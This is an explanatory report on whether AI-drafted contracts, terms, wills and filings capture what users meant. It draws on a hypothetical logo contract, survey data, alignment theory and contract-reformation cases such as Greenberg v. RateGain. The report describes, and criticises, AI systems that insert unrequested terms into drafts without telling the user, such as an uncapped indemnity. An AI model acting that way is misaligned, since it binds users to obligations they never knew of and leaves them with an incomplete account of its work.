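# Whether AI-drafted contracts, terms, wills and filings say what the user meant

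## From a request in plain words to a document that binds

AI-drafted legal documents are contracts, terms of service, wills, tax returns, court papers and similar texts that a person has an AI system write, usually from a short, plain request, and then signs, publishes or files. The systems are mostly general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They run on large language models, which are programs that produce text from patterns learned in a very large body of earlier text. They write fluent documents that courts can often enforce, but these documents may still give users rights or duties they never wanted.

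A binding document is a text that creates, changes or declares legal rights or duties once somebody signs, accepts or files it. The non-expert user is a person without legal training who asks for such a document and will be bound by it. In *Generative Contracts*, Williams imagines Alice selling her used car to Bob. Before chatbots, they could shake hands on it, write something themselves, fill in a form, or pay a consumer lawyer, whose average rate in a 2017–18 survey was $345 an hour. Now they can also ask a chatbot. Williams had GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, write thirteen sample documents, including leases, an employment agreement and a website's terms of service, and judged them simple but often functional and enforceable. Models have improved a great deal since then.

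### Four kinds of binding document

A negotiated contract needs the agreement of everyone it binds. Two people who settle the terms of a car sale or a piece of freelance work may sign a contract and never look at it again. If they fall out, they will both read it closely, and so will their lawyers and perhaps a judge, who was not there when they made the deal. Mik (2026), in *Contractual Deepfakes*, distinguishes the contract as an agreement, which creates the obligations, from the contract as a document, which is mainly proof of them. Someone who asks a chatbot for "a contract" gets only the document.

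A business sets its standard terms in advance and offers them unchanged to many people, as a web shop does with its conditions of sale. A badly chosen clause therefore recurs in every sale. The terms bind no one until a customer accepts them, by signature or by click, and customers have no part in the wording. The non-expert user here is the shop's owner, and the later readers are customers with a complaint, consumer-protection authorities and courts.

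A legal document made by one person, such as a will, needs no other party's agreement. The executor, the relatives and, if they quarrel, a court will study the will after its author has died and can no longer explain what they meant by a phrase.

The remaining kind is a filing to an authority, such as a tax return or a complaint (the document that opens a lawsuit). Nobody has to agree to it. The filer declares or requests something, and the authority acts on it. The main reader is a tax official or a judge, but in a lawsuit the opponent also reads the complaint and looks for weak points.

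### How a language model drafts

A language model writes a document one word or word fragment at a time, each time computing what is likely to come next given all the text before it. These probabilities depend first on the model's training. During pre-training, the model picks up regularities from an enormous amount of text, including contracts. Developers then adjust it using labelled examples and people's ratings of its answers. Users control only the text they give the model for drafting, which consists of the request, any later corrections, and any template, email thread or older contract they supply.

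The request is nearly always much shorter than the document. Someone who types one line asking for a contract to sell a used car has not mentioned the car's defects, a payment that bounces, or which state's law applies, but a contract that looks complete covers all three. The model can ask about them, as a lawyer normally would, or it can fill the gaps itself, in which case it will tend to use clauses common in contracts of that type. Lawyers presumably wrote many of those clauses for particular clients, and the user cannot tell from the draft which side those clients were on. A term that the AI adds without telling the user, on a point the user did not mention, is a silent default.

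Even a model that reasons well and follows every instruction exactly has no instruction on the points the user left out. Mik thinks requests steer a model only weakly, because models often ignore or misread them and fall back on learned word patterns. That view is part of a larger thesis that language models cannot reason, which the models of 2026 have made outdated.

### A constructed example: the designer's logo contract

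In a hypothetical case, a freelance designer asks an AI system for a contract to design a logo for $2,000, with half paid up front. The client will own the logo once it is fully paid for. Either side may stop on two weeks' notice, and the designer then keeps the deposit.

The draft reads like professional work, but three of its clauses do not fit what the designer had in mind.

| The designer's request | The draft | A situation in which it matters |
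|---|---|---|
| The client owns the logo once it is fully paid for | (a) The designer assigns all rights "upon creation" | The client never pays the second $1,000, yet already owns the logo |
| Either side may stop on two weeks' notice, and the designer keeps the deposit | (b) On termination, the designer refunds fees for unaccepted work | The client gives notice before accepting any design, and the designer has to return the $1,000 |
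| Nothing on this point | (c) The designer gives an uncapped indemnity, a promise to cover the client's losses | Another company sues the client for copying its logo, and the designer may owe many times the fee |

These three clauses are ordinary, and they are faults only because the designer wanted something else. A company that commissions design work might want all of them, and a client who received this draft would have little reason to object.

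### Where the meaning can change

Meaning can change at any of four stages: what the user wants, what the user says, how the document is worded, and its legal effect. Legal effect is what a court or authority would hold that the document does in a given situation.

The user's intent is the results they want the document to have in the situations it may have to govern. This intent can be incomplete from the start. The designer, for example, had a firm view about the deposit but none about lawsuits over copied logos.

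What the user says is narrower still, because people leave out facts that seem obvious or that they don't know are important. Part of a lawyer's job is to draw those facts out. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) examines this problem in people who go to court without a lawyer. Their submissions differ significantly from those lawyers prepare, and the paper matches the differences to conditions under which language models perform poorly, such as low-quality input and misleading framing. The argument concerns lawsuits, but it probably applies to contracts too, since a one-line request for a contract also reaches the model without a lawyer having asked any questions.

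A draft can differ from the request even when the request was clear. The designer asked for ownership to transfer on full payment, but the draft transfers it on creation. The refund clause contains the same kind of mistake.

Finally, a clause's legal effect can differ from its wording. Mik mentions that a contract in England and Wales must not break the rule against penalties. If the designer had asked for a ruinous daily charge on late payment and the model had written exactly that, the clause would match the request, but a court might well refuse to enforce it.

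A user who compares the draft with the request therefore checks only part of the chain. The comparison could reveal problems in the ownership and refund clauses. It helps much less with the indemnity, because the request contains nothing to compare it with.

### Why a mistake costs more here

People tend to notice mistakes in ordinary writing quickly. If a colleague's reply shows that they misunderstood an email, the sender can explain. A mistake in a binding document may go unnoticed for years, and the author can't fix it just by explaining what they meant, because a signature generally binds the signer.

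Mik contrasts contracts with software, which people also now leave largely to AI. A programmer can run code to see whether it fails, but a contract cannot be "tested and run" before the parties sign. Its adequacy becomes clear only when they start to perform it or when an adjudicator examines it in a dispute. This slightly overstates the difference, because tests miss plenty of bugs and a drafter can check a contract against imagined situations. But that check relies on predicting what a court would do, whereas a software test can show an actual failure.

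Mik adds that if both sides perform without trouble, nobody may ever consult the document. Smooth performance therefore gives little feedback on whether the contract is sound. A designer could use the same flawed contract with twenty clients who all pay on time, and reasonably think it sound. The designer would discover the problem with the ownership clause only when the twenty-first client didn't pay, after using the clause in all twenty-one contracts.

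People who use AI tools for legal problems may also lack the protections they expect, or any clear route to complain when something goes wrong. The Legal Services Board, which regulates legal services in England and Wales, commissioned the research behind this warning and summarises it in *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services*.

### How many people draft this way

About half of US adults use chatbots, according to the Pew Research Center (2026), which surveyed 5,119 people in February 2026. YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?* reports that the share of American adults who never write with AI fell from 60% to 51% in about a year, while the share who do so at least weekly rose from 12% to 17%. Figures on the use of AI for binding documents are much scarcer, and their quality varies with the kind of document.

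The main figures on AI-drafted contracts come from vendors. Turquay's *AI for Contracts* presents a survey of 1,000 US professionals commissioned by Smallpdf, which sells document software. Of these, 55% had used AI to draft, edit or review contracts. The figure combines the three activities, so the share who had AI write a contract from scratch is presumably lower. The sample consists of employees and business owners, some of whom may have legal training or a lawyer at work. Another vendor survey, Rev's *Survey*, found that only 29% of people were comfortable trusting AI to draft even a simple contract. The two results do not contradict each other, because Rev's survey measured comfort and Smallpdf's measured use. Neither shows how many people without legal help have used AI to write a contract.

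Independent evidence is better for legal disputes. The law-reform charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab surveyed 3,287 people in the UK between December 2025 and January 2026. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports that 1,428 of them had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, and 233 of those (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help with it. Seventy-seven shared their conversations. Drafting was among the most frequent uses, but people mostly wanted complaint letters, refund requests and formal warnings. Few of these would count as binding documents, though they show that people are getting into the habit of drafting with chatbots.

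Court filings are public, so researchers can check them for signs of AI writing. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, ran a commercial AI-text detector on 200 randomly chosen US federal civil complaints for each year from 2019 to 2026. The share flagged rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18.0% in the first months of 2026. False positives are unlikely to explain the rise, since the detector flagged only one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022. The sample includes complaints by both lawyers and people representing themselves, but it underrepresents the second group.

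*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined only people without lawyers, in two large categories of federal cases. Of the complaints they wrote without a court form and filed after ChatGPT's release, 13.9% showed signs of AI drafting, after subtracting the rate at which the same measure flagged older complaints. Over the same period, self-represented plaintiffs' share of all federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' petitions, rose from 11.33% to 16.94%. The flagged complaints cited more authorities than the unflagged ones, but judges dismissed them more often (61.1% against 53.6%). AI drafting may not be the cause, since people with weaker cases may be more likely to use it. Shah and Levy compared self-represented cases as a whole before and after AI and found little change in outcomes. Neither study provides evidence that more polished drafting helped people win.

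Estimates of AI use vary most for tax returns. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Survey of U.S. Taxpayers Who Have Filed* (2026), an independent poll of 1,200 people in March 2026, found that 19% had used AI to help prepare their return, 11% for the first time. Vendors' figures are both higher and lower. Adobe's polling found 26%, according to CBS News' *Should you use AI to file your taxes?*, while a survey by the data company Qlik found 11%, including people who only planned to use AI, according to MyChesCo's *Survey Finds AI Use in Taxes Rising but Privacy Concerns Persist*. In the independent poll, the most common uses were asking about tax rules, choosing deductions and checking for errors, so most of these filers wanted a second opinion and did not have AI prepare the return itself.

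AI drafting is least documented for wills. Trust & Will (2026), a company that sells estate plans online, reports that 30% of Americans trust AI advice on estate planning more than a human attorney's, up from 20% a year earlier. That figure measures trust, and there seems to be no independent count of people who have had AI write their will.

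## What it means to capture a user's intent

A user's intent concerns results, so a document's wording matters only when it changes them. The designer with the logo contract cares who owns the logo if the client stops answering emails, not whether the contract says the client "acquires" it or "takes an assignment" of it.

Intent fidelity is the degree to which a document's legal effect matches the user's intent across situations. For example, a designer's contract may do what the designer wants when the client pays late but not when the client cancels. The definition uses legal effect because a clearly stated wish doesn't help the user if the document doesn't carry it out. Courts mostly go by what a reasonable reader would take the words to mean, even if one signer privately meant something else.

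### Five meanings of "what I wanted"

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people want, noticed some time ago that "want" is vague. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six things an AI system might do: what the user instructs, what the user intends, what the user's behaviour suggests they prefer, what they would want if rational and informed, what is good for them, or what is morally right. For binding documents, a slightly different list is more useful: the literal instruction, the purpose behind it, the user's expectations about particular cases, unformed intent, and the user's interests.

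The literal instruction is what the words of the request ask for. Gabriel's example is King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and got it. Clause (a) of the designer's draft, which transfers all rights "upon creation", fails even the literal instruction. But a corrected clause could follow the instruction exactly and still be useless. Suppose it transfers ownership on full payment but also gives the client a permanent free licence to use the logo from the day of delivery. The client does not own the logo until the second $1,000 arrives, just as the designer asked. But the client has little reason to send the money, and the designer presumably wanted the clause to provide that reason.

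A user's general rule can conflict with what the same user expects in a particular case. Read literally, the designer's request about notice and the deposit lets the designer take the $1,000, give notice the next morning and keep the money after doing little work. A designer who had pictured only the client cancelling might well think that unfair and expect to return the deposit.

Intent is unformed when the user has no view about a situation because they never thought of it. The designer would probably object to clause (c), the uncapped indemnity, on learning that one lawsuit could cost many times the fee, but the clause contradicts nothing the designer said or expected.

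Interests are what is good for the user, whether or not they want it. Charging interest on late payments would be good for the designer, but a designer working for an old friend may not want to. Gabriel finds interests an attractive target for AI, partly because a system that served them would not help people harm themselves. In drafting, though, a system that served interests could overrule the person who has to sign. OpenAI rejects a related idea in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains its rules for how its models should behave. It does not want its models to choose which instructions to obey based on a view of what is good for society, because it values people's autonomy. That reasoning seems to apply at least as strongly to the user's own good.

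The definition of intent used here therefore includes the user's purposes and expectations, as well as what the user decides later on points they had not settled. The literal instruction is evidence of intent, and usually the best evidence. The user's interests are a reason to warn them about a term, but not to change it without asking.

Behaviour is poor evidence by comparison. Gabriel points out that it gives reliable information only about choices people face, so it is hard to infer their preferences about rare events such as emergencies. Contracts matter most in rare events. Behaviour also fits many different goals equally well. A designer who has signed the same contract with twenty clients may like clause (a) or may never have noticed it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) adds that preferences can be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive, meaning that people have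 lowered their wants to fit what they usually get. A freelancer whose past clients all insisted on immediate ownership may have stopped asking for anything better.

### Other virtues of a document

A draft can be enforceable, well written, favourable to the user, accurate and free of invented citations, and still not be what the user wanted.

Most users want an enforceable document, and an unenforceable clause usually defeats their intent. But two friends planning a bakery may want a one-page note of their plans that binds neither of them. If the AI system writes an enforceable partnership agreement, it fails them because the agreement is binding. Style is an even weaker guide to whether a document matches the user's intent. An email in which the designer writes "it's yours once you've paid the lot" has no defined terms or numbered paragraphs, but it is closer to the designer's intent than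 the professional-looking clause (a).

Terms that favour the user are easy to mistake for terms that say what the user meant, because users who get more than they asked for seldom complain. For example, a landlord might let a flat to their sister and want her to be able to leave whenever she likes. A lease with a twelve-month minimum and late fees is better for the landlord on paper, but it is wrong for this landlord because it commits the sister to a year.

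A document can be factually accurate and still not say what the user meant. A will can list every relative and bank account correctly but leave the house to the wrong child. Avoiding invented citations, the best-known failure of AI in court papers, is not enough either. An employee who has lost their job and wants it back could file a complaint in which every cited case is real but the only request is for money.

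A checker can judge all of these qualities from the document, the law and some records, knowing only which side the user is on. To judge intent fidelity, someone has to find out what the user wants.

### The argument that there is nothing to be faithful to

A sceptic can object that on most points the user wants nothing in particular. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. A binding document has some legal effect in every situation that arises under it, including those it does not mention.
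2. The user has thought about only a few of these situations.
3. Where the user has no view, no result can match it or depart from it.
4. So on most points, whoever drafts the document invents an intent and does not record one.
5. So it makes little sense to ask whether the document as a whole captures the user's intent.

Step 1 is hard to deny. The law-and-economics encyclopedia on FindLaw explains that no contract, will or statute covers everything, so the law needs default rules to settle points that the document leaves open. Even a court that refused to enforce incomplete contracts would be applying a default rule.

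Contract theorists have made versions of steps 3 and 4. In *Democratic Defaults*, Stone (2026) cites Richard Craswell's 1989 argument that basing contract law on the morality of promising gives no guidance on how courts should fill gaps. If the designer promised nothing about copied logos, the duty to keep promises cannot determine who pays for the lawsuit.

Step 4 wrongly treats all situations as equally important, when the ones users do think about, such as not getting paid, are often the most likely to cause trouble. Step 3 also needs care, because users can have a view that covers a situation they never thought about. The designer never pictured a client who pays $900 of the second $1,000, or whose cheque bounces, but "the client owns the logo once it is fully paid for" settles both cases. Gabriel borrows a similar idea from the philosopher Michael Bratman, for whom intentions belong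 to larger plans that are typically partial and that people fill in later. The designer's plan, though partial, rules out clauses (a) and (b), so the sceptic's argument does not excuse either.

Other situations would be settled if somebody asked. The designer would probably form a view on lawsuits over copied logos within a minute of being asked whether to pay all of the client's losses, pay up to the fee, or pay nothing. That view may change as the designer learns more, for instance that this client won't sign without some indemnity. This case fits Gabriel's category of informed preferences, which are what a person would want if rational and informed. The choice of options can also steer the answer, but a view the user forms on the spot is still the user's own, unlike a drafter's guess. OpenAI says its models should, among other things, understand the user's goals and clarify assumptions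 and uncertain details. Users' patience limits how much a drafter can ask, since nobody will answer two hundred questions about a $2,000 job.

### How far written terms reveal unwritten ones

A drafter that cannot ask the user about every term might infer the rest. Arbel and Hoffman, in *Generative Gap Filling*, a 2026 paper hosted by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), tested how much of a missing term readers can recover from the rest of the contract. From each of three real contracts, they hid a clause that the parties had agreed on. Readers then chose among four outcomes for a dispute that the clause would have decided. One contract was between a talent agency and a rapper. In the invented dispute, an injury forces the rapper to cancel a show, and the agency still wants its commission. The hidden clause gave the agency its commission unless its own gross negligence had caused the cancellation.

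The 465 lay readers chose correctly 55% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The 48 lawyers and judges scored 59%, and six language models scored 88%. A follow-up question about the hidden clause's details was much harder. About 26% of the human readers answered both correctly, compared with 54% for the models. On a wider set of 119 recent commercial contracts, the models recovered the hidden clause 87% of the time.

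Much of this success came from predicting what such contracts usually contain. Given only the contract's title, the models still scored 68% on the three disputes. On the wider set, they were right 93.6% of the time when the hidden clause followed the usual market or legal rule, and 59.8% when it departed from that rule. A model sorted the clauses into usual and unusual, so the split is approximate. Indemnities were among the hardest clauses to recover, at 61%.

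Arbel and Hoffman conclude that true gaps, where there was no common intent to find, are rarer than scholars suppose. The result counts against the sceptic, because it suggests that people's stated choices constrain their unstated ones. But the parties had settled and written down the hidden terms, and, as Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge, the terms that parties leave out may differ in kind from those they write. Inference from the usual pattern also works worst for users with unusual wishes, such as a designer who wants to keep the deposit even if the client has accepted nothing.

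The result is also hard to apply to AI-drafted documents. In a negotiated contract, the price reflects the risks and the risks affect the cancellation terms, so each clause carries some information about the others. If a model wrote nearly all the clauses from a short request, they may fit together just as well but reveal little about the user. Arbel and Hoffman raise this problem at the end of their paper and suggest that intent may then "migrate upstream" to the user's instructions, making the prompt the evidence of what the user meant. In the designer's case, the prompt is a few sentences long.

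Their main proposal is that courts treat a model's prediction of a missing term as ordinary evidence that the other side can contest. The party offering the prediction would have to disclose the model, version, prompt and settings, and the opponent could run its own query. Parties could also agree on a model in advance through a "Choice of Model" clause, much as contracts now specify which state's law applies. Both sides could then run the draft through that model before signing, see how it would fill each gap, and write their own term where they disliked the answer.

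This suits companies that negotiate many similar deals. Arbel and Hoffman are more cautious about one-off deals, where they see a real danger that the model will miss the social context and get the answer wrong. Users can still test a draft before signing it, without a clause or a court. A designer who asked a model what happens if another company sues over the logo might at least discover the indemnity.

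### What the law does with the remaining gaps

Questions and inference won't cover every situation, and default rules decide the rest. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner distinguished two ways of choosing such rules in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989). A majoritarian default gives the parties what most people in their position would have agreed on, so they don't have to write it down. A penalty default deliberately sets a result that at least one side would not want, which gives that side a reason to raise the point before signing and so reveal information the other side needs.

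Their best-known illustration is *Hadley v. Baxendale*, decided by the English Court of Exchequer in 1854. A broken crankshaft had stopped a mill in Gloucester, and the millers hired the carriers Pickford & Co. to take the shaft to engineers in Greenwich, who needed it as a pattern for a new one. Pickford delivered it late, which kept the mill idle longer, and the millers sued for their lost profits. The contract did not address such losses. The court allowed only losses that arise naturally from a breach, or that both parties could reasonably have contemplated when they made the contract. The lost profits were neither, because in its view Pickford had no notice that the whole mill depended on the shaft.

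Ayres and Gertner read this as a penalty default. A customer with unusually high losses at stake must tell the carrier about them or bear them, and a carrier who knows about them can take more care or charge more. But this incentive works only on people who know the rule. A non-expert user who has never heard of it has no reason to speak up and still bears the loss.

Majoritarian defaults are meant to reflect only what typical people intend. Inheritance law takes a similar approach. Arbel and Hoffman quote the California Supreme Court's view that the rules for people who die without a will should carry out what they most likely intended. Such defaults only loosely match what any one person intends. Schwartz and Scott, in *The Common Law of Contract and the Default Rule Project*, observe that a court-made default that many parties accept has to work across very different trades, almost independently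 of context.

So default rules do not supply the missing intent, but the drafter need not invent one, because courts and legislatures have already worked out in public what applies when a document leaves a point open. This makes silent defaults look worse, since they often replace the legal rule with a term whose origin nobody can trace. In the United States, for instance, a freelancer generally keeps the copyright in a logo until a signed document transfers it. Without an ownership clause, the designer would have been safer against a client who never pays than with clause (a), but a client who did pay would lack the ownership that the designer meant to give.

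The sceptic is right about points on which the user has no view and would form none even if asked, because a draft cannot depart from an intent that doesn't exist. But the draft can still commit the user to something without their knowledge. This is a reason to disclose such terms, even if they would not count as errors under any measure of intent fidelity.

### Hard cases

**Two parties who want different things.** Intent fidelity is always measured against a particular person's intent. The logo client would probably prefer clause (b), the refund. No contract can let the designer keep the deposit and also refund it, so a draft will match one party's intent better than the other's. Bargaining can bring their intents together, because people who settle on a compromise generally want the document to record it.

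Parties sometimes leave a point open on purpose because they could not agree. Arbel and Hoffman distinguish this from oversight and from silence between parties who share an understanding and don't bother to write it down. Where the parties disagreed, they had no shared intent to recover, and an AI system that fills the gap favours one of them. Ben-Shahar (2009), in *A Bargaining Power Theory of Default Rules*, argues that some common gaps, such as a missing price, affect only how the parties divide the gains, so no single term is best for both together. Ben-Shahar explores filling these gaps with terms that favour the party with more bargaining power, since the parties would have reached those terms themselves. For a freelancer dealing with a large company, that would mean something close to the company's terms.

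**A user who wants an unlawful term.** A landlord asks for a lease that lets them change the locks when rent is a week late. Most US states forbid landlords to evict residential tenants without going to court. An AI system that writes the clause follows the instruction, but the clause will not have the effect the landlord wants, and a landlord who acts on it may owe the tenant damages. The nearest lawful alternative, perhaps a short notice period followed by court proceedings, matches the landlord's intent only if they accept it after learning that the lockout is unlawful.

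Even without legal force, the clause could also do harm by frightening a tenant into leaving. Gabriel notes that people can intend to do harmful or unethical things, and concludes that there may be reasons to limit the role of intentions however well an AI system follows them. Intent fidelity is one of several good qualities in a document, and here the system should give it up.

**Contradictory wishes.** A father wants his will to leave the house to his daughter and to treat his two children equally. The house is worth $600,000 and the rest of his estate $200,000. If his son gets the rest, the daughter receives three times as much as her brother. Equal shares would be $400,000 each, so she would have to pay him $200,000 or the executor would have to sell the house. No will can fully satisfy both wishes unless she can find the money. Only the father can decide which wish matters more. If the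 AI chooses for him without telling him, the will departs from his intent either way, because he wanted both.

Someone filing a tax return wants the lowest possible bill, but most of what goes into the return is fact, which the filer can't choose. Leaving out $5,000 of freelance income would lower the bill but make the return false, and in the United States filers sign their returns under penalty of perjury. If an audit found the omission, the filer would owe the tax with interest and quite possibly a penalty. Since intent covers all the situations the document may have to govern, including an audit, the true return suits most filers better, even leaving honesty aside.

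A filer's wish for a low tax bill should guide the return where the law offers a choice. Filers can take the standard deduction or itemise (list their actual deductible expenses), and married couples can file jointly or separately. A truthful return that picks the option with the higher tax departs from the filer's intent. Like the landlord with the locks, a filer who understands the risk and still wants to hide the income has a clear wish that the AI system should not carry out.

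## Whose reading decides, and whether a court will correct the text

If the client in the logo example never pays the second $1,000 and the dispute reaches a court, the judge will start from the signed contract, under which the client already owns the logo. The judge can consider what the designer meant only if a legal rule allows it. Such rules are narrow for contracts and wider for wills. Tax returns and court papers have their own rules.

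### What a signature commits people to

Courts in the United States, England and most other common-law countries follow the objective theory of contract. They hold people to what their words, actions and signatures would have meant to a reasonable person on the other side. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia case, a man wrote on the back of a restaurant bill that he and his wife agreed to sell their farm for $50,000, and they both signed it. He later said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because the buyer had reasonably taken the agreement seriously.

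The theory protects the other party. A logo client cannot see what the designer was thinking or typing to a chatbot, and may turn other designers away because of the signed text.

A related rule, the duty to read, stops signers from escaping a term by saying they never read it. In *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934), a café owner in Wales signed an order form for a cigarette machine without reading the small print, which excluded almost all the seller's responsibility. The machine soon stopped working, but the court held her to the form. The rule has exceptions for fraud and misrepresentation, and modern consumer law strikes down some unfair terms. Most of these exceptions depend on something the other party did. If a chatbot wrongly tells the designer that the draft protects the deposit, the client has not misled the designer.

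Under the parol evidence rule, when the parties meant a document to be the final and complete statement of their deal, neither can use earlier drafts, emails or conversations to add to it or contradict it. Many contracts include an "entire agreement" clause stating that nothing outside the document counts. An AI system that follows the usual pattern may well add one by default, without telling the user. The designer would then find it harder to rely on an email in which the client agreed to pay before owning the logo.

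The rule has two exceptions. Courts can use outside evidence to resolve an ambiguity, or when someone asks them to correct a document that fails to record the real agreement.

### Whether a saved prompt can prove intent

People who draft with a chatbot usually leave a dated, written record of what they asked for, which few people who wrote their own contracts used to have. *Prompts and Large Language Models* (Wang, 2024) examines what a court could do with such a record under Australian law and distinguishes four scenarios.

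| Scenario | Who knew of the prompts | Use in interpreting the contract |
|---|---|---|
| A | One side only | None, because they show only a private intention |
| B | Both sides, whose lawyers agreed on them but left them out of the contract | Possible if the wording is ambiguous |
| C | Both sides, whose lawyers attached them to the contract | Full, because they are part of the contract |
| D | Both sides, who agreed on them without lawyers | Possible if the wording is ambiguous |

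In scenarios B and D, the prompts resemble any other record of negotiations. If the contract is clear and the prompts contradict it, the contract will probably prevail. Wang sees two ways around this. A party could argue that a promise in the prompts formed a separate side contract, provided it is consistent with the main one. Or the prompts might show that the parties had a binding deal before the model wrote it up, as may happen when two people settle their terms in a joint prompt and mean to be bound at once.

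Wang also thinks the parol evidence rule may weaken as more people draft without lawyers, but calls an automatic exemption for prompts a little far-fetched in Australia. The article describes American contract law as dominated by a "subjective" theory, which is misleading, since American courts also go by outward appearances. They do differ on outside evidence, which judges in California, for example, admit more readily than judges in New York.

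The designer is in scenario A, because the client never saw the request. Wang thinks that even these private prompts could be evidence when someone asks a court to correct a mistake that both parties made. That seems right, but a private prompt proves only that one of them was mistaken. The chat can also hurt the user. If it shows that the model explained clause (a) and the designer replied "fine", the client's lawyer will want to use that in court.

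### Three ways to correct a contract

The simplest correction is to interpret an obvious slip sensibly. If the logo contract required the designer to pay the designer $1,000 on delivery, a judge could easily read it as the client's obligation. English courts do this when it is clear both that the wording is wrong and what the parties must have meant. The three bad clauses in the designer's draft are ordinary terms, so a judge has no reason to suspect an error. Fluent drafting makes this remedy less useful, because a fluent clause with the wrong meaning rarely looks like a mistake.

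The other two ways change the text itself. American lawyers call this reformation, and English lawyers call it rectification. Vice Chancellor David (2026), in *Greenberg v. RateGain Adara, Inc*, sets out the Delaware rules:

1. For mutual mistake, both parties must have been wrong about a material part of the document. They agreed on one thing, tried to write it down, and failed.
2. For unilateral mistake, one party was wrong, and the other knew it and kept silent.
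3. In either case, the parties must have reached a specific earlier understanding that differs materially from the text.

The person asking for the change must prove all this by "clear and convincing evidence", which means the judge has to find the claim highly probable and free from serious doubt. This standard is stricter than the usual civil one, which requires only that a claim be more likely than not, but less strict than the criminal one of proof beyond reasonable doubt. Delaware courts require this much proof to keep signed contracts difficult to change.

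### The stock options that never vested

In 2019, Ari Greenberg and his brother Benji sold their social-media marketing company to RateGain, an Indian travel-software company. Both were to stay on and receive 1,000 options each to buy RateGain shares. Under Indian law, the options could not vest (become usable) for at least a year.

On May 31, the brothers' side noticed a flaw in the draft of Benji's employment agreement. From April 2020, about two months before his options would vest, RateGain could dismiss him for the company's poor results. The lawyers moved the date to June, and RateGain agreed.

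They drafted a separate, shorter letter for Ari and proposed a more generous solution than Benji's. If the company dismissed Ari early, he would stay on the payroll without duties until the options vested. RateGain's chief negotiator called this "preposterous", deleted it, and inserted a right to dismiss Ari for poor results at any time after March 31, 2020. The change was visible in a marked-up draft. Ari's lawyers accepted it the same day, and he signed.

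The company missed its targets. Ari's employment ended on June 1, 2020, ten days before his options would have vested.

One of his advisers had reported by email that RateGain agreed to give him the "same equity as Benji", and RateGain's executives had told the brothers by phone that their first options were "guaranteed to vest". David still refused to change the letter. The two sides had exchanged drafts for five days without firmly agreeing on anything until the last one, so there was no earlier understanding for the letter to misstate. RateGain's witnesses also testified credibly that they had meant what they proposed, which ruled out a mutual mistake.

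The claim of unilateral mistake also failed because RateGain had no reason to think that Ari had misunderstood. RateGain had marked the change clearly, and his team of six advisers had accepted it. Ari weakened his case by changing his account of the mistake. He first blamed a ten-day delay in closing the sale, and only later claimed that the parties had agreed on guaranteed vesting.

A designer without a lawyer might get more sympathy, since a client has less reason to assume the designer understood every clause. But the judge's main point still applies. Exchanging drafts is about the plainest way to communicate in a negotiation, so people who send a draft are telling the other side that they want its terms.

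### A document that did too much

English courts ask similar questions. 33 Bedford Row's *Rectification (Collatory Case)* quotes the four traditional requirements for rectification: the parties had a common intention on the point, they expressed it outwardly, it continued until they signed, and a mistake kept the document from reflecting it.

The leading modern case is *FSHC Group Holdings v GLAS Trust* (2019). According to Mayer Brown's *Mistakes will happen* (2019), FSHC had agreed to provide security as part of a corporate deal in 2012, but a 2016 review found that one piece of it, over a shareholder loan, was missing. The parties signed two deeds that filled the gap but also placed extra obligations on FSHC. According to the law firm Wiggin, the trial judge found that both sides had meant only to supply the missing security, and that their communications showed this. The Court of Appeal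 dismissed the appeal against rectification.

The court also settled which kind of intention counts, as Latham & Watkins' *English Court of Appeal Confirms Proper Test for Common Mistake Rectification* explains. If the parties already had a binding contract and the later document fails to carry it out, the court judges the earlier contract objectively, by what the parties outwardly agreed. If they had no earlier contract, the court asks what each of them actually intended. They must also have understood from their communications that they shared that intention.

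English claimants need only show that their account is more likely than not to be true, but in practice judges want convincing evidence before they override a signed document. Judges can also rectify a document when only one party was mistaken, if the other knew of the mistake and unfairly stayed silent.

FSHC's deeds resemble an AI draft with silent defaults, since both add obligations nobody asked for. But FSHC could prove a shared intention to do no more than fill the gap. The designer and client never discussed lawsuits over copied logos, so they had no shared intention either to include the uncapped indemnity or to leave it out. Reformation makes a document match what the parties intended, so it cannot help on points where the user's intent is unformed. Unlike the default rules that fill gaps, it cannot supply a term that nobody had in mind.

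### Why the designer would probably lose

Suppose the client first learned the terms from the AI's draft, read it and liked it. The client made no mistake and had no reason to suspect that the designer had made one. The designer's prompt proves that the designer wanted ownership to transfer on full payment, but the client never agreed to that, so reformation would impose a bargain the client had not made.

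The designer's position improves if the two had first settled the terms by email, with the client writing, "Agreed, the logo is mine once I've paid the full $2,000." If neither then read the draft closely, both signed believing it matched the emails, which is a mutual mistake. If the client did notice clause (a) and kept quiet, the designer could claim unilateral mistake, but would have to prove that the client had noticed. In both cases the email is the main evidence, and the prompt supports it by showing that the designer still wanted the same terms when the draft was written.

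The owner of a web shop has even less chance of getting a court to correct the text. Thousands of customers accept the shop's terms without discussing them, so they have no earlier understanding with the owner. The owner can publish better terms for future sales but is bound by the old ones for sales already made.

The effort and cost of suing are a further obstacle. Ari Greenberg sued in March 2023, went through a three-day trial and lost in January 2026. Few people would put even a fraction of that effort into a dispute over a $2,000 logo, so a designer with a good claim may never bring it.

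### Wills, where one person's intent governs

Courts try to carry out what the person who made a will meant by it. They have less reason than with a contract to protect readers who relied on the wording, because nobody bargains for a will. They still demand strong proof of what the person meant, because that person can no longer testify and the witnesses often stand to inherit.

American courts long refused to correct a will whose meaning was clear. The California Supreme Court abandoned that rule in *Estate of Duke* (2015). Irving Duke wrote his will by hand in 1984, when he was 72 and his wife was 58. He left her everything, but if they died "at the same moment," two charities would share the estate. She died in 2002 and he died in 2007, a situation the will did not cover. Two nephews claimed the estate under the rules for people who die without a will, even though Duke had expressly disinherited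 all relatives he didn't name.

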